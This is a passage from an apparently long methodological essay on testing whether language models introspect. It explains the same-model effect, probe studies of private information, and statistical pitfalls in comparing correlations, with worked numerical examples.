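*Uninformative reports* fit no model better than any other. A model that misunderstood the question and answered at random would produce this pattern.

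*Informative reports without introspection* fit similar models better than dissimilar ones, and they fit the target no better than expected from its similarity of 1. If the only reference were a distant model, this would look like self-access, because the target's value of .20 is well above the distant model's .14.

A *same-model effect* occurs when a model's reports fit that model better than the trend across other, increasingly similar models predicts. Song and colleagues test for it with a regression that controls for similarity.

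### How large a gap near-identity allows

The closer the reference model is, the smaller the jump can be. To see how much smaller, let m be the target's reported preferences, a its direct preferences and b the reference model's direct preferences. Rescale each list to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two such lists is the average of their products, so the gap between the two report correlations is

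corr(m, a) − corr(m, b) = average of m × (a − b)

If a and b have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a − b is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). Its standard deviation is the square root of that. Writing the average product as a correlation times this standard deviation gives

gap = corr(m, a − b) × √(2(1 − ρ))

Or, in terms of the two readings, with the direct preferences standardized:

gap = corr(ΔMeta, ΔDirect_A − ΔDirect_B) × √(2(1 − ρ))

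The first factor is the correlation between the reports and the difference between the two models. The second depends only on how similar the models are. With ρ = .98, the second factor is √0.04, or .20. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the gap can't exceed .20. If the reports correlate at .25 with the difference, the gap is .05.

Even these figures are generous. To reach the ceiling of .20, a model would have to report only how it differs from the reference model and leave out everything they share. A model that reported its own preferences perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with itself and .98 with the reference, a gap of just .02. Real reports are far from perfect. In Song and colleagues' grammar experiment, no model's reports had a correlation above .25 with its own direct preferences. If such reports consist of the model's own preferences plus unrelated noise, the gap shrinks in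 proportion, to .25 × .02, or .005:

| Similarity (ρ) | Largest possible gap | Gap with perfect reports | Gap with noisy reports (.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .63 | .20 | .050 |
| .90 | .45 | .10 | .025 |
| .98 | .20 | .02 | .005 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 300 test items and a ρ of .98, chance alone would typically move the gap for one pair of models by about .01, twice the effect in the last column.

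If a model's reports were its own preferences plus unrelated noise, there would be no same-model effect. The reports would have a correlation of .25 × ρ with every reference model and .25 with the target itself, for which ρ is 1. The target would therefore fall exactly on the trend, as in the pattern without introspection. To produce the jump in the invented example, the reports need a correlation of about .25 with the difference between the target and its seed variant. The target's own direct preferences have a correlation of only .10 with that difference, so the reports would have to follow what is peculiar to the model more closely than the model's own preferences do.

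If the reference model is an exact copy of the target, its direct preferences are the same as the target's on every item, so the gap is zero even if the target has perfect access to its own probabilities. Similarity also depends on the test items. Two models with a ρ of .98 on one set of sentences might have a ρ of .80 on another, and the gap for a perfect reporter would then rise from .02 to .20.

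## Choosing test items on which models differ

The value of the comparison depends on how often the target and reference models differ on the test items. Suppose the target model always reports correctly which of two sentences it is more likely to produce. If the two models favor different sentences in 20 of 100 pairs, the target's reports match its own preferences 100 times and the reference model's 80 times. If they differ on only one pair, the counts are 100 and 99, and a mistake on that pair would reverse the result.

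Easy items, such as the sentences about the keys, therefore hide self-access. Tests of behavior also have this problem. *Strangers to Themselves* puts the model-specific share of the measurable variation at about .04 to .97, depending on the test.

### From 1,048 sentence pairs to 294

For their experiment on grammar, Song and colleagues took 670 pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, with ten for each of 67 types of grammatical contrast. They added 378 pairs that earlier researchers had collected from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* to test on native speakers. The two sentences in each of these differ by only one word.

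Song and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which more than 95% of the models gave the same answer, leaving 294 of the 1,048 pairs (28%). If each of the 21 models counts once, 20 models in agreement make up 95.2%, so a pair stays only if at least two models disagree with the rest. The easy pairs they dropped had contributed much of the apparent agreement between reports and probabilities. Among the OLMo-2 models, the average correlation between one model's reports and another's direct preferences was .36 on all the pairs and .14 on the 294. They also ran their main analysis on all the pairs, which guards against a conclusion that depends on the selection.

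The filter is crude in two ways. It records which sentence a model favors but not how strongly. If one model has a ΔDirect of 6.0 for a pair and another has 2.0, they count as agreeing, although an introspecting model could report this difference. If they have 0.1 and −0.1, they count as disagreeing, although they hardly differ. The filter also counts disagreement among all 21 models, which range from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. A pair can pass the filter because two small models got it wrong, even though the OLMo-2 seed variants, which provide the most informative comparison, have almost identical preferences on it.

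### Word prediction without a right answer

The experiment on word prediction used four sets of 1,000 items. To make an item, Song and colleagues took a string of 8 to 25 words, removed the last word and found an alternative of matching frequency. These are their examples, the first slightly shortened:

| Set | Beginning | Original word | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love … and proposing | marriage | fielder |
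| Recent news | Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their | base | untrained |
| Nonsense sentences | ani division good allay tolerant spite despite | stark | crusader |
| Random words | Onoclea click bachelorhood cannon fodder Gavialidae polished fatalism baryta | inadmissible | savours |

The Wikipedia sentences come from articles that the site's editors list as especially important, and the models were very probably trained on them. The news sentences date from October 26 to 30, 2024. The OLMo-2 and Llama training data ended in December 2023, and Qwen-2.5 came out in September 2024, so none of these models can have been trained on the news sentences. Mistral's model came out in November 2024 with no published cutoff, but Song and colleagues think its training data probably didn't extend past October.

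New text alone doesn't make the models differ much, because every developer trains models to predict ordinary sentences, and any good model will predict "base" after the line about olive oil. Song and colleagues therefore made the other two sets. They made the nonsense set by replacing each word of a news sentence with another of the same part of speech, and the last set by drawing words at random. Neither set has correct continuations, so the models' preferences can differ more, and a model can't rely on knowing the right word.

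Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels in their experiment for a similar purpose. The new labels still corresponded to a definite pattern in the model's internal activity, so a model with access to that activity could in principle have predicted them perfectly. Likewise, a model assigns definite probabilities to "stark" and "crusader", even though neither word makes sense.

Models still share some knowledge that bears on items with no right answer. In the nonsense set, the original word still has the part of speech that the sentence calls for, and Song and colleagues think this is why models preferred it. Models may also agree about gibberish because they have all learned which words are common and which tend to occur together. Some of the prompts also suit these items badly. When both strings are gibberish, the question of which is the better English sentence has no good answer, though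 the question of which one the model is more likely to produce still has a correct answer.

### How agreement can mask private information

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have missed evidence of self-knowledge because models agree so often. They asked whether a model's internal states contain information that another model's states lack about whether the first model's next answer will be right.

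The experiment used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A *self-probe* uses the target's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether the target will answer correctly. An *external probe* makes the same prediction from another model's hidden states for the same question. The probes measure what information is available in the hidden states. No model reports anything in this experiment, and a model might be unable to report that information.

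Ashuach and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into a public and a private part. The public part includes the topic of the question, which any model can recognize. The private part includes whether this particular model has managed to recall the fact. If the private part helps predict correctness, the self-probe should do better than every external probe. They call the difference the *premium gap*:

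premium gap = AUC(self-probe) − AUC(best external probe)

AUC is the same measure as Phalod's AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and each also served as an external model for the others. Another external model was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search and comparison but doesn't answer questions. Three datasets contained factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two contained math problems (MATH and GSM1K). The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory, without the documents that usually come with them.

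On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe did better than the best external probe. Probes on Gemma's hidden states were also especially good at predicting the other models' correctness, which suggested that Gemma's states were simply more informative about questions in general. In mathematics, no self-probe had an advantage.

But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. With so much agreement, any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma will be right is also a sign that Llama probably will be. An external probe can therefore use Gemma's private information in place of Llama's, and match the self-probe even if Llama has private information of its own.

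Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On these subsets, self-probes had a significant advantage, reported as about 5%, for all three models on all three factual datasets. They still had no advantage in mathematics. Nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, showed the same pattern.

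They then added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as an external model. The premium gaps in this version, averaged over layers, were:

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +.018 | +.034 | +.021 | +.025 | −.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .000 | +.018 | −.012 | +.020 | −.011 |
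| Qwen-2.5-7B | −.010 | +.015 | −.007 | +.015 | −.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −.010 | +.022 | −.006 | +.015 | −.009 |

All the factual gaps on disagreement items in the table are statistically significant, whereas on Mintaka only Llama's gap was significant. The gaps are small in absolute terms. For the three original models, they are 3% to 7% of the distance from the best external probe's score to a perfect score, which is apparently also what the 5% figure means. The gaps and these percentages imply approximate scores. For Llama on HotpotQA, the best external probe scored about .79 and the self-probe about .77 on all questions. On the disagreement items, they scored about .52 and .54, both close to chance.

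The factual gap was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects each model's retrieval of facts from memory. When they gave the target only the names and nouns from each question, probes on its hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the signal therefore appears to come from familiarity with the people and things mentioned.

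### A signal that points the wrong way

On a disagreement item, the external model is right exactly when the target is wrong. The external model's private information about its own answer therefore pushes the external probe toward wrong predictions, which can produce a premium gap even when the target's hidden states contain no private information.

Suppose the target and the external model answer 100 questions, and are both right or both wrong on 80 of them. Of the questions both get right, 80% are easy, and of those both get wrong, 80% are hard. The other 20 are half easy and half hard. The external model's states indicate perfectly whether it will be right, while the target's states indicate only whether a question is easy or hard, which is public information. Because the models usually agree, the external probe learns to predict that the target will be right whenever the external model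 will be. The self-probe predicts that the target will be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones.

| Target's answer | External model's answer | Questions | External probe correct | Self-probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **All questions** | | 100 | 80 | 74 |
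| **Disagreement only** | | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The external probe does better across all questions, but the self-probe leads by 50 percentage points on the disagreement items, even though it performs only at chance there. In this example, only the external model has private information.

Ashuach and colleagues knew that the external signal reverses on the disagreement items, and they chose not to train on those items because a probe could learn to exploit the reversal. In the example, an external probe trained on them would predict the opposite of the external model's result and be right every time. Training on all the questions avoids this, but the external probe then relies on a signal that fails on every test item.

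In their appendix, they respond to a related objection, that disagreement items are unusually hard and a model's own states may be more useful on hard questions. They reply that added difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but a reversed signal would also hurt the external probe more. In the example, the external probe falls from 80% to 0 and the self-probe only from 74% to 50%. The growth of the gap in later layers doesn't rule out that explanation, because the external model's memory of the facts would also build up through its layers.

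Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar reversal within single models. A model's judgment of whether an answer is correct is usually right, and Lu tested probes on the cases where it was wrong. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. They had learned to use the model's judgment as a stand-in for correctness, which produced wrong rankings when the model was mistaken.

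The factual result in *Masked by Consensus* is still some evidence of private information. If neither model in a pair had any, there would be no reversed signal and no obvious reason for a gap. A gap therefore suggests that at least one of the two has some, but doesn't show which. If so, at most one of the three original models could lack it, since gaps appeared between all of them. The mathematical result is stronger than it looks, because no gap appeared even though the selection favors one. This applies mainly to MATH, which had more than 2,500 disagreement items for each pair of models, compared with between 142 and 216 for GSM1K.

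A better test of whether the target has private information is whether its self-probe beats chance on the disagreement items. In the example it doesn't. The scores implied by the published figures for the three original models are mostly a little above chance, between about .50 and .57. But public information could explain part of that, for example if the target is better at sports questions and the external model at music. A probe on a third model's states would be a useful control. It could learn that the target is good at sports, and the third model's own successes wouldn't be reversed by construction, because on each disagreement item its correctness could match that of either of the other two models. Lu's study suggests another remedy, which is to also keep the items on which the two labels agree and estimate the influence of both labels together.

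Even with these controls, *Masked by Consensus* would not show the kind of self-access that Song and colleagues test for, because its external models come from different developers and learned from different text. If Llama's states reveal that Llama knows a certain actor, the states of a seed variant of Llama would probably reveal that too.

### Disagreement between seed variants

The reversal doesn't apply to Song and colleagues' measure, which treats the reference model's direct preferences as something to predict, not as a source of predictions. A researcher could therefore select only the items on which two seed variants favor different strings. If the target's reports reflect only knowledge that the variants share, they should fit both variants equally well on these items, since neither variant is closer to that knowledge.

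This holds only if the researcher selects items by the models' direct preferences and ignores the target's reports. Choosing items on which the target's reports conflict with the reference model's preferences would by itself make the target seem better at predicting itself. Song and colleagues' filter does use reports, but it pools them over 21 models, so no single model has much influence on it. An averaged OLMo-2 model would also be a poor reference for this kind of selection. It is probably closer than any single seed variant to what the variants share, so reports based on shared knowledge would fit it better than they fit the target, which could hide real self-access. Using each seed variant in turn as the target avoids this problem.

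Few items would survive. If two models' direct preferences have a correlation of ρ, follow a normal distribution and don't lean toward either string on average, the share of items on which they favor different strings is

share = arccos(ρ) / π

For a ρ of .80 this is about 20%, but for .98 it is only 6%, or 64 items in a set of 1,000. To get 1,000 such items, a researcher would have to start with nearly 16,000. Collecting that many sentence pairs from linguistics journals would be a lot of work, but a short program can generate that many random word sequences.

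## Computing the score: from correlations to a same-model effect

The researcher now has a list of direct preferences for each model and a list of reported preferences for each combination of model and prompt. In the grammar experiment, 21 models, eight prompts and 294 sentence pairs give 6,174 direct preferences and 49,392 reported ones. The score is an estimate of the same-model effect computed from these preferences.

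### From lists to a matrix

Let M_A stand for model A's reported preferences across the items and D_A for its direct preferences. Song and colleagues correlate M_A with D_B for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, and average over the prompts. This gives a square matrix of 441 values. The 21 values on its diagonal show how well each model's reports fit its own probabilities, and the other 420 show how well they fit another model's. Here is a matrix for two models, with invented values:

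| | A's probabilities | B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A's reports | .25 | .22 |
| B's reports | .27 | .26 |

The order of the models matters because A's reports correlate at .22 with B's probabilities, while B's reports correlate at .27 with A's probabilities. A second matrix holds the similarity of each pair, r(D_A, D_B), which is the same in either order.

### The published regressions

A *regression* finds the coefficients that best predict one quantity from others. Song and colleagues predict each value in the first matrix from the similarity of the two models and their category of kinship:

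r(M_A, D_B) = β₀ + β₁ × r(D_A, D_B) + β_category

*Self* is the baseline category, so its coefficient is zero. Each of the other four categories has a coefficient that measures how far its pairs lie above or below the self pairs after allowing for similarity. A same-model effect would make these coefficients negative.

Suppose each model's reports correlate at .25 with its own direct preferences and at .20 × ρ with those of a model whose similarity to it is ρ. The regression would then give β₀ = .05, β₁ = .20 and a coefficient of −.05 for every category other than self. For a self pair it predicts .05 + .20 = .25, and for a pair with a ρ of .70 it predicts .05 + .14 − .05 = .14. Song's team also ran a version without the similarity term, but a negative coefficient there could just mean that the models in a category are less alike.

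Every self pair has a similarity of exactly 1, so the regression estimates the slope β₁ only from the other pairs and extends a straight line to 1. If those pairs have much lower similarity, the line extends far beyond the data and can be wrong if the true relationship is curved. Suppose correlations without self-access followed .25ρ². A pair with a similarity of .70 would have a correlation of .12, and the tangent line at that point would reach only .23 at 1. The self pairs' actual correlation of .25 would then look like a same-model effect of .02. If the correlations instead leveled off near 1, as .25 × [1 − (1 − ρ)²] does, the tangent line would reach .27 and could hide a real effect of the same size.

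The coefficient for seed variants depends least on the straight-line fit, because their similarity is already close to 1. Neighboring checkpoints could cover more of the range just below 1. But only the OLMo-2 models have seed variants, while the self baseline averages all 21 models. If OLMo-2's reports fitted every model's probabilities .05 worse than the other models' reports did, that alone would lower the seed variants' coefficient by roughly .03, which would look like evidence of introspection.

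A separate regression on the OLMo-2 models avoids that problem by asking only whether the two models are the same:

r(M_A, D_B) = β₀ + β_self × [A = B]

The bracket is 1 for a model paired with itself and 0 otherwise, so β_self is the average of the diagonal minus the average of everything else. This version doesn't require fitting a straight line, but it doesn't control for similarity either. The eight OLMo-2 models, three seed variants and an averaged model in each of two sizes, give 8 self pairs, 24 pairs of the same size and 32 pairs of different sizes. Suppose each model's reports have a correlation of .20 with its own probabilities and with those of its same-size siblings, and .17 with those of the models of the other size. β_self would be .017 even though the reports show no self-access. This error biases the result toward finding introspection, so it can't explain why Song and colleagues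 found none.

### A gap in one direction can mislead

For a single pair of models, the most direct score is the *simple gap*:

r(M_A, D_A) − r(M_A, D_B)

In the two-model example, the difference is .25 − .22 = .03. This is not enough to show self-access, because B's reports also fit A's probabilities better than B's own, .27 against .26. A's probabilities are easier for both models to predict, perhaps because A has fewer quirks. Song and colleagues found a difference of this kind on Wikipedia and news sentences, where the probabilities of smaller models were easier to predict.

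The *double difference* averages the gaps in both directions:

[r(M_A, D_A) − r(M_A, D_B) + r(M_B, D_B) − r(M_B, D_A)] / 2

In the example this is (.25 − .22 + .26 − .27)/2 = .01. Each value in the matrix equals the overall average of .25, plus or minus .015 for the model that reports, .01 for the model whose probabilities are predicted, and .005 for whether the two match. The simple gap includes .02 because A is easier to predict. The double difference adds this .02 once and subtracts it once, so it cancels.

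Ecologists have the same problem when they test whether populations are adapted to their home sites. They move organisms from each site to the others and measure how well they do. A population may do better at home than away only because its home is a good site, and it may do better than newcomers at its own site only because it is healthier in general. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, recommend comparing all the matched combinations with all the mismatched ones, which removes both distortions. The two-model example shows the same thing:

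| Comparison | What can distort it | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's reports against its own and the other's probabilities | How easy each model is to predict | .03 | −.01 | .01 |
| Both models' reports against one model's probabilities | How good each model's reports are | −.02 | .04 | .01 |

*Me, Myself, and π* compares predictors of the same model, as in the second row. Models predicted their own outputs better than other models did on average (p = .021, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). This comparison works well even when a model is hard to predict. Qwen3-235B predicted itself much less accurately than the other models predicted themselves, but still more accurately than they predicted it. *Strangers to Themselves* makes the comparison in the first row and reports an average self-advantage of .02. Neither result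 controls for how similar the models are.

The double difference doesn't control for similarity either, so it is still a raw self-advantage unless the two models are near-identical. In a complete matrix, the average of all double differences equals β_self in the OLMo-2 regression, so β_self already controls for differences in how easy the models are to predict and how good their reports are.

The protection is complete only when these two influences are additive, as they are in the example. With correlations they often multiply, because noise in a model's reports weakens all of its correlations by the same factor. Suppose neither model has self-access and both report only shared knowledge. A's reports correlate .25 with that knowledge and B's .05, while A's direct preferences correlate .90 with it and B's .60. The double difference is then (.225 − .150 + .030 − .045)/2 = .03 instead of zero.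 An error this large requires models that differ greatly in both respects, which seed variants normally don't.

### Reports against the difference between two models

Another option is to subtract one model's direct preferences from the other's on every item and correlate the reports with the result:

corr(M_A, D_A − D_B)

This *difference correlation* measures whether A reports a stronger preference on the items where its actual preference is stronger than B's. The researcher must first rescale both lists to the same variance. If A's direct preferences had twice the standard deviation of B's, the difference would mostly reflect A's preferences. With a ρ of .95, reports that correlate at .25 with both models would then correlate at .23 with the difference, even without self-access. After rescaling, that correlation is zero.

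For rescaled lists, the difference correlation is the simple gap divided by √(2(1 − ρ)). If ρ is .95 in the two-model example, the divisor is .32, so A's gap of .03 becomes .09 and B's gap of −.01 becomes −.03. Averaging these gives .03, which corrects for ease of prediction as the double difference does.

The division makes results from close and distant reference models easier to compare. Suppose A's reports correlate with other models' preferences in proportion to those models' similarity to A, and correlate with A's own preferences no better than that trend predicts. If the correlation is .20 for A and .14 for a reference model with a ρ of .70, the difference correlation is .08, and it falls toward zero for reference models closer to A. If the correlation for A is instead .25 and the rest of the trend stays the same, the difference correlation rises from .14 for the distant model to about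 .27 for a seed variant with a ρ of .98. Such a rise would be strong evidence of a same-model effect. The division adds no information, however, because it multiplies the gap and its chance error by the same factor, which is five when ρ is .98.

A test of the gap between two models has to account for both correlations using the same list of reports. Finding that one correlation is significant and the other isn't doesn't show that they differ. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, points out that with 120 observations a correlation of .180 is significant and one of .179 is not. In simulations of ten tests designed for overlapping correlations, five had false-positive rates far from the intended 5%. The other five performed about equally well, although none worked well with every kind of non-normal data. For the gap of .03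 with a ρ of .95, a standard formula for such tests gives a p of about .10 with 294 items and about .002 with 1,000.

### Why a partial correlation finds self-access that isn't there

It may seem better to ask how well A's reports predict A's probabilities once B's probabilities are held constant. The *partial correlation* measures this:

[r(M_A, D_A) − r(M_A, D_B) × ρ] / √[(1 − r(M_A, D_B)²)(1 − ρ²)]

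Suppose A's reports reflect only what both models know. They have a correlation of .25 with each model's direct preferences, and the models have a ρ of .95. The simple gap and the difference correlation are both zero, as they should be. The partial correlation is

(.25 − .25 × .95) / √(.9375 × .0975) = .0125/.302 = .04

The false result arises because B's direct preferences are an imperfect measure of shared knowledge. Let S be the shared knowledge, and let u_A and u_B be the quirks of the two models. Give all three a variance of 1 and make them unrelated to one another. Then

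D_A = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × u_A

D_B = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × u_B

M_A = m × S + noise

where M_A also has a variance of 1. D_A and D_B have a correlation of ρ, and M_A has the same correlation with both, r = m√ρ. If the researcher could hold S itself constant, nothing would remain, because r is exactly the product of M_A's correlation with S (m) and D_A's correlation with S (√ρ). But she holds D_B constant, which mixes S with B's quirks and so removes only part of S. The numerator becomes r − rρ, or r(1 − ρ), and the whole expression simplifies to

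spurious partial correlation = r/√(1 − r²) × √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]

This value is above zero whenever r is positive and ρ is less than 1. When r is .25, it is .09 if ρ is .80 and .03 if ρ is .98. In the two-model example, B's reports correlate more strongly with A's probabilities than with B's own, yet B's partial correlation is still positive, at .01.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In the paper's simulated data, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to .33. Across 10,000 simulations, the false association was significant 92% of the time.

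More data make this error worse, because a larger sample makes even a small spurious correlation significant. For a partial correlation of .04, the chance of a significant result is about 11% with 294 items, 26% with 1,000 and over 98% with 10,000. An appendix to *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* shows that in the extreme case, where two quantities depend only on a third, any noise in measuring the third produces a partial correlation of 1 between them.

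Averaging several reference models gives a better measure of shared knowledge. With three equally similar seed variants, the spurious partial correlation in the example falls from .04 to .02, and with ten it falls to .006, but it never quite reaches zero. In *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, Press (2025) simulated one hidden variable that affected many measured ones and found that a false association persisted as the analysis controlled for more of them. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error as part of the analysis. For near-identical models, the double difference is simpler and doesn't require such an estimate.

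The regression on all 21 models also depends on measuring its control variable well. If similarity on the test items only roughly measures how much the models' knowledge overlaps, the slope β₁ will usually be too shallow. The regression will then attribute some of the effect of similarity to the categories and make distant models look worse than self, which would also bias the result toward finding introspection.

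### Pairs that share models

The 441 values in the matrix come from only 21 models, and each model contributes to 41 of them. If one model's reports are unusually noisy, its whole row will be low. Song and colleagues ran ordinary regressions, which *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* warns against for data of this kind because they treat every value as independent.

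This can make p-values too small or too large. When the categories being compared contain different models, the comparison appears to rest on more evidence than it does, so its p-value tends to be too small. In the complete OLMo-2 matrix, differences between models cancel out of β_self but still add to the unexplained variation. This tends to make the p-value for β_self too large, so a small same-model effect would be harder to detect.

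Blanquart and colleagues solve this by giving every row and every column its own coefficient:

r(M_A, D_B) = constant + γ_A + ψ_B + α × [A = B] + error

Here γ_A measures how good A's reports are in general, ψ_B measures how easy B is to predict, and α is the advantage of a matching pair. For P models, the matrix leaves P² − 2(P − 1) − 2 independent pieces of information for estimating the error. That is 48 for the eight OLMo-2 models and none for two models, so in the two-model example, where α is .01, the matrix alone can't show whether this is chance. In simulated experiments with eight populations, this test detected local adaptation 80% of the time, while a test that compared each population at home and away detected it 9% of the time. To use this statistical model for introspection, a researcher would add a term for similarity or limit the matrix to seed variants of one size.

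The error term should reflect variation between pairs of models. The grammar experiment has 129,654 combinations of an item and a pair of models, and treating these as independent would make trivial differences look certain. *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population*, which studied barley and two of its pathogens, likewise tested α against variation between pairs of populations instead of individual plants.

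*Permutation tests* avoid assumptions about the error by repeatedly shuffling the data and checking how often the shuffled data give a result as large as the real one. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* describes using these tests in regressions on pairs of animals, and favors a version that shuffles what the other variables don't explain. These methods usually shuffle the animals' labels, so the rows and columns of the data matrix move together. Shuffling language models' labels this way would keep every self pair on the diagonal, so it could test the effect of similarity but not the same-model effect.

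To test the same-model effect, the researcher has to shuffle only the columns. If reports reflect only shared knowledge, it shouldn't matter which seed variant's probabilities she matches with which variant's reports. She can compare the average of the true matches with the average under every other assignment. Three seed variants in each of two sizes allow 6 × 6 = 36 assignments, so p can't be lower than 1/36, or about .03. Five in each size would allow 14,400.

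The test items are also a sample, and another set of sentences would give somewhat different correlations. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) recommends mixed-effects models for experiments of this kind because they can account for variation between subjects (here, language models) and between items at the same time. They do this with *crossed random effects*, which estimate both kinds of variation when every language model sees every item. Since a correlation is the average of the products of two rescaled readings, a researcher could analyze the products item by item, with random effects for the reporting model, the predicted model, their pairing, the prompt and the item. The analysis should also include a random effect for the type of grammatical contrast, since BLiMP has several sentence pairs of each type. Random effects have a drawback when there are few language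 models. In Blanquart and colleagues' simulations, treating sites and populations as random detected slightly more real effects but also produced more false positives.

### What a non-significant result can rule out

A non-significant same-model effect may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing the smallest effect worth detecting and testing whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger. The usual procedure tests both an upper and a lower bound, but for introspection only the upper bound matters, because the question is whether the data rule out a meaningful same-model advantage.

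Suppose the double difference between seed variants is .006 with a standard error of .010, so it isn't significantly different from zero. The one-sided 95% upper limit is .006 + 1.645 × .010, or about .022. This rules out an effect of .05 but not one of .02. Song and colleagues report coefficients and significance levels for their regressions but don't test the same-model effect against such a bound.

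The bound should depend on how similar the models are. A gap of .02 is small for models with a ρ of .70, but for models with a ρ of .98 it is the gap that would result if a model reported its own preferences perfectly. When theory doesn't suggest a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. Such tests can also be unreliable at this scale. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which the standard test for a single correlation missed its intended error rate when the sample and the bounds were small. A researcher should run simulations with realistic numbers of models and items before relying on the result.

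Even a tight bound on the average same-model effect leaves the effect in any one model uncertain. If one of 21 models had an effect of .10 and the others had none, the average would be only about .005. *Play Favorites* (2025), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, estimates a separate self-bias for each model, along with a bias toward models of the same family. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. An average over those models would have partly hidden both tendencies. A regression for introspection could also estimate a separate same-model effect for each model, although each estimate would use far fewer comparisons.

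## What the measure found in 21 open-weight models

Song and colleagues applied the measure to 21 open-weight models, all from 2024: OLMo-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion), Llama-3.1 and 3.3 (8 to 405 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion). The Qwen and Llama families include both base and instruction-tuned models. The researchers did not train the models for the task, because they wanted to know whether introspection had emerged on its own. Some earlier positive results had come from models trained to predict their own behavior.

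### Accurate answers that often disagree with the probabilities

Every model chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, both by its probabilities and by its answers to every prompt. A model that couldn't follow the questions would not have done this, so misunderstanding alone can't explain a missing same-model effect.

The two methods still disagreed on many individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's κ of about 0.25 between them, where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. For example, if each method picked the grammatical sentence in 85 of 100 pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 75 pairs. With a κ of 0.25, they would agree on about 81 and have only five or six of their 15 mistakes in common.

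This weak agreement suggests that a model may use different knowledge to answer questions about sentences than to write them. It doesn't rule out a same-model effect, because a model's answers could match its own probabilities poorly but still better than they match another model's.

Size affected the two methods differently. In models below 70 billion parameters, probabilities were more accurate than prompts, and in models of 70 billion or more, prompts were more accurate. A regression on the individual answers confirmed that prompts gain more from size (p < .0001). If it measures size in billions of parameters, its coefficients imply these accuracies:

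| Parameters | By probabilities | By prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 85% | 83% |
| 70 billion | 85% | 89% |
| 405 billion | 86% | 93% |

The fitted curves cross at about 14 billion parameters, well below 70 billion, so the crossing point is only approximate. Results from probabilities hardly improve with model size, while results from prompted answers improve by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues think larger, newer models may handle the extra work of answering a question better.

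Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The sentences in each pair differed only in emphasis. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Probabilities were again more accurate than forced-choice prompts in small models, but the prompts did significantly better in one Qwen3.5 model and three Gemma 4 models, all with 12 to 31 billion parameters. The largest Gemma model chose correctly 95.3% of the time with the better of two prompts.

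Prompts may have become more accurate than probabilities at smaller model sizes here partly because of the test. Models rarely produce unrequested capitals or boldface, so Pasternak suspected that the probabilities of such sentences are a poor guide to which emphasis is right. A forced-choice prompt avoids this problem by showing the model both sentences. When he replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, accuracy measured by probabilities fell further than accuracy measured by forced choice. Forced choice then significantly beat the probabilities in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

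### Grammar: better fit between similar models, but no advantage for self

For the main analysis, Song and colleagues used the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. They measured the *fit* of a model's reports to a set of probabilities as the correlation between the two across these pairs, averaged over the prompts. The fit of a model's reports to its own probabilities averaged about .13 and never exceeded .25.

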